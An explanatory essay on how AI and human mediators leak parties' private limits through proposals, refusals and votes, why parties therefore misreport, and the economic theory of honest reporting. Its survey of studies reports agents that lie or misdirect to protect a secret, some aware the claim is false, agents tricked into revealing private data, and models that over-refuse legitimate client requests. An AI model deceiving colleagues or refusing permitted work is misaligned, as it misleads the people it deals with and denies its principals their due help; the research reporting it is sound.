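# Strategic misreporting to an AI mediator that is expected to leak

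## What does a mediator do, and how can it leak without repeating anything?

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) defines mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, who ends a dispute by ruling on it, a mediator can only propose a settlement. Either side may reject the proposal and fall back on its outside option, which is whatever it gets without a deal, such as a trial, another supplier or unsold goods. Mediators do much of their work in caucuses, which are private meetings with one side at a time. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti) describes going back and forth between such meetings as a common form of mediation in economic disputes.

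The mediator can be an AI. Adri, for example, handles small disputes such as withheld rental deposits. Renee Jackson, who founded the company behind it, explains in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that it interviews each party in a separate private chat and then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement to both. Human mediators tend to propose terms later. *Private caucuses with mediators* (2015) reproduces an account of one mediator, Ms Klerman, who kept her private talks confidential so that the parties would be candid, and who frequently made a "mediator's proposal" if bargaining had stalled toward the end of the day. Both mediators hear each side in confidence before they propose anything.

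In economics, a party's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as the most it would pay or the strength of its case. Its report is what it tells the mediator about its type, true or not.

Parties have good reason not to tell each other their types directly. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's own agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would know how far the price could rise. Similarly, *Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) cites reports that lawyers often resist making the first settlement offer because they fear it will signal a weak case. A leak can hurt more in a lawsuit than in a sale, because a defendant who learns that the plaintiff's injuries are slight also lowers its estimate of what it would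 lose at trial, while a seller who learns the buyer's ceiling still values the goods as before. *Redesigning Disclosure Norms in AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) describes a "bargainer's dilemma" in which each side withholds information to protect its position, which often results in an inefficient contract. It proposes an AI that takes private inputs from both sides and drafts the terms.

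There is some evidence that people open up in private. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, had two coders observe 51 hearings at a dispute settlement centre in western New York, and found that disputants gave more information in caucus than in joint sessions. The disputants were not necessarily more truthful, though, and a caucus also takes the opponent out of the room, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. Miller and Gertner suspected that mediators help partly by filtering what each side hears. They added that a complete argument would have to explain why disputants report honestly to the mediator.

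### A price that gives a report away

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine and the seller's cost is 60. Neither knows the other's figure. Each reports a figure to a mediator, which proposes the midpoint if the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's. Both report truthfully, so the mediator proposes 80, and each would gain 20 at that price. This rule is standard in economics and appears in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), where the two bids settle the trade. Here, either side can still refuse.

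The seller knows the rule, its own report of 60 and the mediator's price of 80, so it can work out that the buyer reported 2 × 80 − 60 = 100. The seller can now refuse 80 and ask for 99. A buyer who believes that the seller will not go lower does better to pay 99 and gain 1 than to get nothing, so the leak can reduce the buyer's gain from 20 to 1. The buyer can likewise work out that the seller reported 2 × 80 − 100 = 60, and offer 61. Which of them profits depends on whose final demand is more credible, and they may lose the deal if neither gives way. This is inferential disclosure, in which a party learns the other's report from what the mediator does without being told it.

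Cryptographers meet the same problem in secure multi-party computation, which lets several people compute a result from their private numbers without revealing them. The field's standard definition of security allows a participant to learn anything it can work out from the result and its own input. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) examines the average salary, which researchers in Boston had computed in this way to study the gender pay gap. With two participants, each can recover the other's salary exactly. The paper also proves that a participant learns the same amount whatever number it enters. Likewise, a seller who falsely reports 70 to the mediator and sees a proposal of 85 can still work out what the other party reported, since 2 × 85 − 70 is again 100. Larger groups give protection that a mediator between two parties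 lacks. With at least five bystanders also in the computation, a typical salary loses less than 5% of its entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outsider is about it.

The seller's calculation works because the rule is simple and the seller knows it. Few mediators publish a formula. In Clifford Chance's *Settlement proposals from the mediator* (2016), the lawyers Iain Roxborough and Matthew Scully guess that a mediator would arrive at a proposal by combining the merits, the parties' negotiating positions and where the talks seemed to be heading. They warn a party that has made concessions in caucus to think twice before agreeing to such a proposal, because the level proposed "may subliminally reveal something of the party's view of its position". This is a judgement based on a handful of cases, and it doesn't establish how much a proposal reveals. Researchers have begun to measure that for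 AI intermediaries.

A mediator that tells the seller "the buyer will go to 100" has plainly broken a confidence, and a rule can forbid it. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Bar Association, the American Arbitration Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, prohibit a mediator from conveying "directly or indirectly" what it hears in a private session without consent. The standards do not define "indirectly". If the word covered every proposal that a confidence had shaped, the mediator could never act on confidences and would have little reason to hear them.

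### Refusals, delays and votes

Under the midpoint rule, the mediator announces that it has no price to propose only when the buyer's report is below the seller's. A seller who reported 60 therefore learns from the announcement that the buyer reported less than 60, while a seller who reported 5,000 learns almost nothing because it expected no proposal anyway. Miller and Gertner found this asymmetry in the settlement escrow, a scheme they designed in which an agent secretly takes an offer from each side of a lawsuit. If the defendant offers at least what the plaintiff demands, the court imposes the midpoint; otherwise the agent announces only that there is no settlement. A defendant who made a serious offer concludes from this announcement that the plaintiff's damages are high, but a defendant whose offer no plaintiff would have accepted learns nothing from it.

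A mediator might also decline to propose a price because the price would expose someone, but the refusal can expose them too. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* presents an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in which a database holds three secret numbers and an auditing program blocks any answer that would let the user work out one of them. The user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and gets a refusal. If the largest were more than 5, the answer would be safe, since the user could not tell which of the three it was. The answer would expose the numbers only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals that they are. This happens because the program uses the secret numbers to decide whether to refuse. If its refusals depended only on the questions and answers the user had already seen, they would reveal nothing.

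With delays and silences the seller has to reason in probabilities. Say that it puts a 30% chance on the buyer's ceiling being 70 and a 70% chance on its being 100. Say also that this mediator tends to go back with more questions when the two reports lie close together, so that a proposal takes more than a day in 60% of cases with a 70 buyer and in 10% of cases with a 100 buyer. A day passes and nothing comes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ceiling is 70 is now

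(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

A prompt proposal would instead have lowered the estimate from 30% to 16%. These numbers are illustrative, but economists have derived inferences of this kind for bargaining without a mediator. In the model from *Bargaining with incomplete information* (Cramton, 1984), a high-cost seller stalls by making offers that no buyer would accept. The buyer can therefore infer from stalling that the seller's costs are high, and the seller can infer from a rejection that the buyer's valuation is below a certain cutoff.

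The parties' answers to a proposal also reveal information. In the usual "double-blind" procedure, each side replies to the mediator privately, and there is a deal only if both accept. A party that refuses never finds out whether the other accepted, which Clifford Chance considers the procedure's attraction. But a party that accepts and then hears there is no deal can tell that the other refused, as Advocate Magazine (2023) points out. Adri's designers chose open votes, while keeping each party's private comments from the other side. A buyer who votes for 80 while the seller votes against it has shown that it would pay at least 80, and the seller can bargain up from there. Jackson says the company is transparent with users about this. The parties can then vote on revised proposals, each of which may reflect something one of them has told Adri in the meantime.

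### When a leak does its damage

The seller demands 99 before anyone has accepted anything, and can do so only because a mediator's proposal isn't binding. In Miller and Gertner's escrow, by contrast, offers that cross settle the case at once, so a defendant who then realises that the plaintiff had a weak case can't use that knowledge.

Erdogan and colleagues tested how knowing the other side's limit affects bargaining between AI agents. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same language model, haggled over one item for up to six messages. In one version they learned only whether a profitable price existed, which is roughly what the existence of a proposal would tell them. In another they learned both sides' exact limits, as they would from a midpoint. The researchers scored each outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split; in the machine example, a price of 80 would score 1 and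 a price of 99 about 0.1. With exact figures, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7 and from 0.77 to 0.57 for GPT-5.1, but rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Because the agents received the figures outright, the experiment doesn't test whether they would have noticed a leak.

Other damage comes after talks fail. According to Miller and Gertner, a plaintiff who has learned that the defendant expects to lose may spend more on discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) and will no longer drop the case. Clifford Chance's lawyers mention a milder version, in which the proposal leaves the opponent with unrealistic expectations of what it can eventually get. Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion call the risk in failed negotiations "information theft" and propose that some information pass to the other side only once the contract takes effect.

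Making a deal binding does not protect the buyer from leaks that affect later dealings. If the buyer accepts 80 and the seller works out the 100 that evening, the purchase is safe, but the seller will remember the figure when the buyer returns for a second machine, and may mention it to other suppliers. Miller and Gertner note that some defendants refuse to settle to keep a reputation for toughness that deters future suits, and they doubt that their escrow would help much in such cases.

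### Two reasons to misreport

A buyer who foresees all this may decide not to report 100. It might do the same even with a perfectly discreet mediator and a seller who draws no inferences and accepts any price that covers its cost. Reporting 80 instead of 100 lowers the proposal from 80 to 70, but the buyer loses the deal if the seller's cost is above 80. If the buyer thinks every cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely and expects the seller to report truthfully, its best report is about 67, which brings an expected gain of about 33, against 25 for the truth. Misreporting to steer the proposal in this way is called shading when a buyer understates what it would pay, and inflating when a seller overstates its cost. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses the case in which both sides act strategically, where each party's offer depends on its own limit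 and its beliefs about the other's.

Fear of a leak is a separate reason to misreport, as a different pricing rule shows. Suppose the mediator proposes a fixed price of 80 whenever the buyer reports at least 80 and the seller at most 80. The buyer's report can no longer move the price, and with a discreet mediator the truth does at least as well as any other report, which economists call the truth-telling condition. Now let λ be the probability that the seller learns the buyer's report by any route, such as an inference, a careless sentence, or a human supervisor who can read the private chats, as Adri's can. If λ is one in four, and a seller who learns the report insists on a price 1 below it, then reporting 100 costs the buyer 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 on average. Reporting 81 costs the buyer nothing, because a seller who learns of it asks for 80.

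Real parties will often have both motives. Clifford Chance's lawyers worry that a party will hide its flexibility to steer the mediator away from proposing something far from its preferred terms. They also describe the fear of a leak, since the level of the proposal could reveal a concession. Either motive can lead a party to withhold information, by leaving it out or giving it only coarsely, and someone watching the caucus could not tell which motive was behind it. Better secrecy would remove only the fear of a leak, so the buyer who reports 67 to a perfectly discreet mediator would still do so.

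## How much do AI intermediaries reveal in practice?

A buyer deciding whether to report 100 or 81 needs an estimate of the leak probability λ. No study seems to have measured λ directly for an AI mediator that hears both sides and proposes a price. Studies of AI mediators have mostly examined other questions. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human and AI mediators could see the disputants' preferences, but the study tested whether they could calm a dispute and find trade-offs.

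Most of the evidence comes from agents that represent one side, such as an assistant haggling for a buyer. These agents leak when they reveal their client's secret to the other side. A mediator has a harder job because it owes confidentiality to both parties and its proposals have to depend on what they told it, so the agents' leak rates can't serve as values of λ for a mediator. The rates do show how well current models keep a secret while using it, which a mediator also has to do.

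### Secrets that agents state outright

The simplest failure is to tell the other side the client's limit, meaning the worst terms the client would accept. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) ran 17 open-weight models through 1,435 simulated negotiations over matters like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent knew its client's limit. Liu counted a disclosure only if that figure appeared in a sentence with words marking it as a limit, so an ordinary offer at the same price did not count. Depending on the model, agents disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Some of the models were very small, and Liu switched off or restricted their step-by-step reasoning, so the upper figures probably don't describe the strongest systems.

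Liu also measured how much disclosure reduces the client's gain. A simple rule-based agent captured on average 70% of the gain available to its client. When Liu added one sentence stating the client's limit and changed nothing else, the agent captured none of it. This follows from the design, because the programmed opponent responds to a disclosed limit by offering exactly that amount and refusing to move, like the seller who insists on 99. Liu notes that today's AI opponents often fail to exploit a disclosed limit.

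An agent can also avoid leaks by refusing to help its client. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on 36 situations in which an agent acts for a client while talking to someone whose interests may conflict with the client's. They counted it as a failure if the agent leaked, gave in to pressure, or refused a legitimate request from its own client. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. Three failed in at least 53.6%, almost entirely through refusals, but leaked in only 3% of trials, compared with 12% for the nine. Li and Shi also tried adding instructions and extra training, and each reduced one kind of failure but increased another. Similarly, a mediator could keep every confidence by making useless proposals that ignore what the parties told it.

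Their test separates outright leaks from what they call "posture". For example, an agent selling a car might never mention the seller's minimum price but remark that she seems eager to sell, which gives the buyer a reason to bid low. A mediator could easily make the same mistake when it encourages one side to accept an offer.

Some opponents try to extract secrets. MIT researchers ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over a chair, a tenancy and a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives a total of over 180,000 and quotes Vaccaro's warning that AI agents can be "easily tricked into revealing their private information". One entry that tricked its opponents in this way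 was among the best at claiming value for itself. In the 2025 version, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer agents may be harder to trick.

### Secrets that a listener can work out

AI agents seem to hint at private facts much more often than they state them outright, so counting only outright statements misses what others can infer from hints. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of agents negotiating in groups, a separate model classified each private fact in the transcripts as fully, partly or not disclosed. GPT-4 agents, which had to infer which facts were sensitive, fully disclosed 11.0% of them and partly disclosed 48.8%.

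In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured inference more directly. A second model, which had never seen the client's private record, read the agent's reply and listed the private facts it could infer. A judge then compared these guesses with the truth, giving more weight to more damaging facts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a leakage score of 37%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation.

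Huang and colleagues then used the reconstructed facts as a training signal. In 8-billion-parameter models, this cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points and raised usefulness to the client by up to 11 points. The training appears to avoid the trade-off that Li and Shi found, at least on these tasks, which Huang and colleagues designed so that an agent could complete them without the private facts. The result may not apply to a mediator setting a price between two secret limits, because the mediator needs to know those limits.

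An AI agent may avoid stating a secret and still reveal it through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. In 1,383 sessions, an agent that had learned a private fact wrote in its notes that it would not share the fact. In 784 of these sessions, or 57%, its later choices on a website revealed it. These agents evidently knew what was private, so reminding them would not have helped much. A negotiator's choices include its offers, and *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) considers an observer who infers a hidden budget from a sequence of offers.

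A model's writing can carry traces of a secret even when it is about an unrelated subject. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story. A reader model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reader was right 79% of the time for stories by Llama 4 and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. When told to avoid everything associated with the word, most models strayed so far from it that the reader usually picked the wrong story. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reader was right only 25% of the time, so someone who reversed its answers would be right 75% of the time.

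Picking between two candidates is easier than working out a buyer's ceiling without any. With up to 20 guesses and no candidates, the reader named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials for Opus 4.6 but only 1 of 30 for GPT-5.4. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told nearly the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A mediator could similarly make its wording reveal little by sending proposals in a fixed form with no explanation, although the price would still depend on the reports.

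### Refusing without giving the reason

Mediators often need to steer away from an option because of something one party has told them in private. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies such a situation by simulating a company in which personal AI agents divide up tasks for four employees over Slack. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different tasks, one of which means working with an engineer called Bob. Both women avoid Bob because of his repeated harassment and sexist comments, and each has confided this to a colleague outside the team in messages that her own agent can read. Declining Bob's task is harder because both women are better qualified for it than for the other one, and because the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking anyone who declines a task for "the actual obstacle".

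An agent trying to keep Alice away from Bob can disclose her reason, give a false or misleading one, decline to explain, or eventually give in and accept the task. Declining to explain is both honest and discreet, but it is hard to keep up. Colleagues can see that Alice is well qualified for the task and can check her calendar, so the longer her agent refuses, the more likely it seems that the problem is Bob. The refusal depends on the secret and so gives evidence about it, as with the database program that refused to name the largest number.

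Many agents revealed the reason while apparently believing they had kept it secret. They typically wrote something like "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me". This names nobody, but everyone in the channel knew who was on the ticket, and Bob could read the message too. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that, in their last check before posting, they tended to look for names and not for what a reader could infer. They usually disclosed the reason when the procedure made it hard to put off answering, for instance when a deadline was close or a colleague asked a direct yes-or-no question.

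Taraz and colleagues varied how firmly they instructed the agents to keep information confidential. At every level, they ran each of seven open-weight models ten times, with one agent for Alice and one for Carol, for a total of 140 agents.

| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the preference about Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected without a false claim | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
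| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Not to reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

A false claim here is one that the agent's own information contradicts, such as saying that Alice is especially well prepared for the other task. Misdirection means presenting a true fact as if it were the real reason. Both were more common when agents received any confidentiality instruction, but the strong instruction produced no more deception than the moderate one. Under the moderate instruction, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. In a smaller test, the results barely changed when the strong instruction also included an order never to lie on Alice's behalf, with 30 of 100 agents making false claims compared with 28 without the order.

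Deception did not get the work assigned either. Under the moderate instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, mostly because neither agent would give in. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Taraz and colleagues tested separately, tended to disclose, while Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed but often misdirected.

The instructions protected only what the agents regarded as confidential. Alice had also admitted in the same private conversation that she was unprepared for the other task. Under the strong instruction, 16% of agents still disclosed this kind of fact about their own employee, compared with 25% under no instruction. None of the agents that disclosed it had treated it as confidential. A party talking to a mediator faces the same risk if they disagree about which remarks are private.

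The results come from a single invented scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not expect the rates to hold elsewhere. The 1% counts only what agents wrote, so it leaves out colleagues who guessed the reason from an unexplained refusal. But a mediator would face much the same choices as Alice's agent did if Alice told it that she won't work with Bob, and Bob asked why it never proposes putting them together. A false explanation might protect Alice, but if Bob sees through it, he has reason to doubt whatever else the mediator tells him.

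### One model with several people's confidences

A few recent tests come closer to mediation, because a single model deals with several people who have different secrets. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) includes scenarios with a central coordinator, such as one that collects salary expectations from several people without revealing anyone's figure to the others. With no privacy instructions, the coordinator's leak rate ranged from 6% for Qwen3-235B to 20% for MiniMax M2.1, and five of the other six models fell between 10% and 14%. These are probably the closest published figures to a mediator's λ. But the coordinator gathered information, whereas a mediator also has to turn it into a proposal that each side can examine for clues.

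Wang and Jiang found that privacy instructions sharply reduced full disclosures but produced new partial ones, an effect they call the "abstraction paradox". An agent with no instructions might not mention a person's diet, while one that has learned a discreet phrase for it might mention "some health considerations" and so reveal that there is something to hide. Across all their scenarios with three or more participants, the average leak rate rose slightly, from 11% to 13%. Even with the fullest instructions, agents still commonly disclosed information through combinations of facts that looked harmless. It may therefore be safer for a mediator to say nothing about a topic than to refer to it tactfully.

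Protection can also weaken as a conversation goes on. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models guarded sensitive records, such as a salary database, that only some users were allowed to see. Some users lied about their authority to get access. The researchers scored each model out of 100 for privacy and for usefulness to authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, which matters for a mediator that goes back to each side many times. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for usefulness, while GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9. The task was easier than a mediator's in one respect, because a rule specified exactly who could see what.

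The size of the audience can also affect how much an assistant leaks. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested an assistant that speaks for one employee, using 562 invented workplace conversations. It compared replies that only one colleague would see with replies to the whole group, and told the models in both cases that certain information was unwelcome to the recipients. Six of the seven models leaked more to the group. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 14% to 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 10% to 23%. In a separate test without that warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of conversations. Strict privacy instructions cut this to 9%, but also reduced the share of replies that took the user's needs into account from 82% to 66%. A mediator's proposal to both parties is also a group message, so it has to be safe for each of them to read.

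Telling the mediator less would reduce what it can leak but also make its proposals worse. Erdogan and colleagues had an AI mediator propose trades in 30 simulated markets and varied how much it knew about what each side valued. With complete information, its proposals came close to the largest possible joint gain. With little or only coarse information, the two sides did better by negotiating directly, since they could learn from each other's offers. The mediator also had a different goal and different instructions from the negotiators, so the difference may not be due to information alone. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in meeting scheduling, where GLM-5.3's success rate dropped from 85.2% to 75.0% when participants disclosed only part of their availability.

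### People who entrust agents with real limits

Some people are willing to tell an AI agent their price limits anyway. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office market in December 2025, in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In interviews of under ten minutes, the employees told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price, and what they would pay for things they wanted. The agents bargained with each other on Slack and closed deals without asking for approval. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, 46% of the employees asked said they would pay for such a service.

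Anthropic did not measure leaks, but one agent announced in its advertisement seeking a bicycle that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller asked for $75 and they settled on $65, so the announcement apparently did little harm, though $100 was the standard budget every participant received. The participants were volunteers using their own employer's product to trade with colleagues, and half the items sold for $12 or less. Their openness is weak evidence of what a defendant would tell a mediator in a lawsuit. Anthropic warns that agents in more adversarial markets might be manipulated into revealing information.

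Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. If people don't notice when a weaker agent costs them money, they may not notice when a leak does either, so using a mediator repeatedly might teach them little about λ.

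## When is it in a party's interest to tell a mediator the truth?

Even a mediator that never leaks can't count on honest reports if it uses the midpoint rule, which rewards a buyer for understating what they would pay. Under some other rules, each party does best by reporting honestly. Economists have identified these rules for a mediator that keeps every confidence and commits in advance to a rule everybody knows. Their results show how much honest reporting can achieve, and so how much the parties stand to lose if they expect a leak.

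### Honesty and obedience

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), starts with a trustworthy mediator to whom each party speaks separately and in confidence. After hearing all the reports, the mediator recommends an action to each party, such as accepting a price. A party can spoil the plan by lying about its type or by ignoring the recommendation.

To state the conditions exactly, write U(r, d | t) for what a party of type t expects to get if it reports r and then responds to recommendations according to a plan d, while everyone else is honest and obedient. Let f be the plan of following every recommendation. The truth-telling condition is

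U(t, f | t) ≥ U(r, f | t) for every false report r,

and the obedience condition is

U(t, f | t) ≥ U(t, d | t) for every other plan d.

A rule can meet both conditions and still fail, because a party may lie first and then disobey. Economists call this a double deviation. For example, a strong party might lose by claiming to be weak and accepting a poor offer, but gain by claiming to be weak, learning from the offer that its opponent is weak too, and then fighting. The full condition therefore compares honesty and obedience with every combination of a report and a plan:

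U(t, f | t) ≥ U(r, d | t) for every r and every d.

A rule that meets this condition for every type of every party is a communication equilibrium, a concept from Myerson (1982) and Forges (1986). *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) describes Myerson's model as one in which people both hold private information and choose their own actions, so lying and disobedience both matter.

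### Making honesty pay in a sale

Myerson's lecture includes an example of a trading rule that gives a party reason to lie and one that doesn't. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to a seller, and either 100 or 20 to a buyer, with equal probability. The first rule sets the price at the midpoint of the two reported values. If a seller who values the object at 0 reports this honestly, it gets 50 from a buyer who values the object at 100 and 10 from one who values it at 20, for an average of 30. If it claims a value of 80 instead, it gets 90 from the high-value buyer and makes no sale to the low-value one, for an average of 45, so it lies.

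The mediator can remove the temptation by changing what happens when one party is eager and the other reluctant. It now proposes a trade in only five out of six such cases, at the reluctant party's own limit, which is 20 for the buyer or 80 for the seller. Two eager parties still trade at 50. An honest eager seller now expects

½ × 50 + ½ × ⅚ × 20 = 33.3,

and one that claims to be reluctant expects ½ × ⅚ × 80, which is also 33.3. The lie no longer pays. In exchange, the parties miss a profitable trade one time in twelve, and no rule of this symmetric kind can keep them honest with fewer missed trades.

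Myerson notes that this rule works only if the parties talk to the mediator separately. If an eager seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported 100, it would get 50 by telling the truth and an average of ⅚ × 80 = 66.7 by claiming to be reluctant. It therefore lies again, although the mediator's rule hasn't changed.

Myerson's example also assumes that the parties accept any proposal that leaves them no worse off. But an eager seller can infer from a proposal of 50 that the buyer is eager too, and could respond by demanding 99. To justify the assumption, Myerson suggests that the buyer would read a new demand as a sign that the seller is eager and about to back down. That belief may or may not be realistic, and a full analysis has to include the decision to accept.

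### Why economists need to study only honest reporting

A mediator could ask for ranges instead of exact figures, hold several rounds of talks or collect sealed bids. There are too many such procedures to check one by one, but the revelation principle makes that unnecessary. By this principle, a mediator can reach any equilibrium outcome of any procedure with a rule under which the parties report truthfully and obey its recommendations.

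The proof constructs a new mediator that misreports on the parties' behalf. Suppose each party misreports in the way that serves it best under the original procedure, given how the other misreports. The new mediator asks for the truth, works out what each party would have reported, applies the original procedure to those false reports, and recommends what each party would then have done. Neither party can gain by lying to this mediator, because a party that could would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, and that strategy was already its best.

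Suppose that under the midpoint rule both limits are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the two reports settle the trade. In a well-known equilibrium, a buyer at 100 reports 75 and a seller at 60 reports 65, so they trade at 70. In an honest version of the rule, the buyer would report 100 and the seller 60, and the mediator would shade both figures itself before proposing 70. The buyer pays the same price either way, but in the honest version it has told the mediator that it would pay 100, instead of giving only the figure of 75. This makes no difference if the mediator keeps the reports confidential, but a leak could reveal more about the buyer.

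The principle is most useful for proving limits. If no honest rule can produce an outcome, no other procedure can either. It doesn't guarantee that people will be honest, since a rule with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones.

### A dispute between parties who may be strong or weak

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses a dispute in which the parties can reject whatever the mediator proposes. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), students played a version with simple numbers. Two parties divide a prize worth 1. Each is strong or weak with equal probability, and knows only its own strength. If they fight, the prize shrinks to 0.7. A strong party gets the full 0.7 against a weak one, while two equally matched parties expect 0.35 each. The fight could be a war, or a lawsuit in which legal costs consume 30%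 of the claim.

Proposing an equal split doesn't work, because a strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.525 from fighting, which is more than half. The mediator therefore asks each side privately how strong it is. The following rule makes peace most likely.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong party and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise an equal split |
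| Both strong | Proposes an equal split with probability 1/2, otherwise makes no proposal, and they fight |

If both parties report honestly and accept any proposal, they fight only when both are strong and the mediator makes no proposal. That happens with probability ¼ × ½ = 12.5%, so there is peace 87.5% of the time.

A weak party has an obvious reason to claim strength, since that could bring it 0.7. If it tells the truth, it gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and, against a strong one, an average of ⅝ × 0.3 + ⅜ × 0.5 = 0.375. Its overall expectation is

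½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.375 = 0.4375.

If it claims to be strong, it does better against a weak opponent, averaging ⅝ × 0.7 + ⅜ × 0.5 = 0.625. Against a strong opponent it gets 0.5 half the time, and the rest of the time it has to fight and gets nothing. This comes to

½ × 0.625 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.4375.

The two are exactly equal, so a weak party is only just willing to be honest.

The mediator must sometimes withhold a proposal from two strong parties, even though both would rather take half than fight for 0.35. If it always proposed an equal split to them, a weak party could expect 0.5625 from claiming to be strong, so it would lie. Real mediators may not be able to commit to leaving a dispute unsettled when they could settle it.

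A strong party poses a different problem, which is whether it will accept half. It receives this offer in three-eighths of cases with a weak opponent and in half of cases with a strong one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it faces a weak opponent is

(½ × ⅜) / (½ × ⅜ + ½ × ½) = 3/7.

Fighting is then worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as accepting. The party accepts only because its opponent may well be strong. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would refuse, since fighting would be worth 0.7.

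If the strong party claimed to be weak and accepted whatever the mediator proposed, it would expect only 0.4375, well below the 0.525 it expects from honesty. It could also try a double deviation, claiming to be weak and then fighting regardless, but it would get 0.525, no more than from honesty. Hörner and colleagues found that double deviations become a more serious problem when fighting is more destructive, which in this version means that it destroys more than a third of the prize. A strong party may then want to pose as weak and fight only if the proposal shows that its opponent is weak. To prevent this, the mediator sometimes proposes an unequal split to two weak parties, so that a party that has reported weakness can't tell what the other one reported.

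### What the mediator gains by hiding reports

Myerson uses the term obfuscation for proposing an equal split after different pairs of reports. To see what it contributes, suppose instead that the two parties announce their strength to each other at a peace conference, and a public lottery then chooses a proposal or ends the talks. A strong party that hears its opponent admit weakness won't accept less than 0.7, so the weak party always gets 0.3 against a strong one. A weak party that reports honestly can now expect ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.4, down from 0.4375.

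Claiming strength also becomes more attractive, because it now always brings 0.7 against a weak opponent. To keep weak parties honest, two parties that both claim strength must fight in 80% of cases instead of 50%. This lowers the overall chance of peace from 87.5% to 80%. Obfuscation therefore prevents more than a third of the fights that occur under the best honest open talk.

The mediator does this without hiding everything. In five out of eight matches between a strong and a weak party, the proposal of 0.7 reveals to the strong party that its opponent is weak. By then this does no harm, because 0.7 is as much as the strong party could get by fighting.

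Secrecy also makes up for the mediator's inability to enforce a settlement. An arbitrator, who could enforce one, would give 0.625 to the strong party and 0.375 to the weak one, and would also achieve peace 87.5% of the time. A strong party that knew its opponent was weak would reject 0.625 if it could. The mediator gives it the same amount on average by sometimes proposing 0.7 and sometimes 0.5, and the party accepts both.

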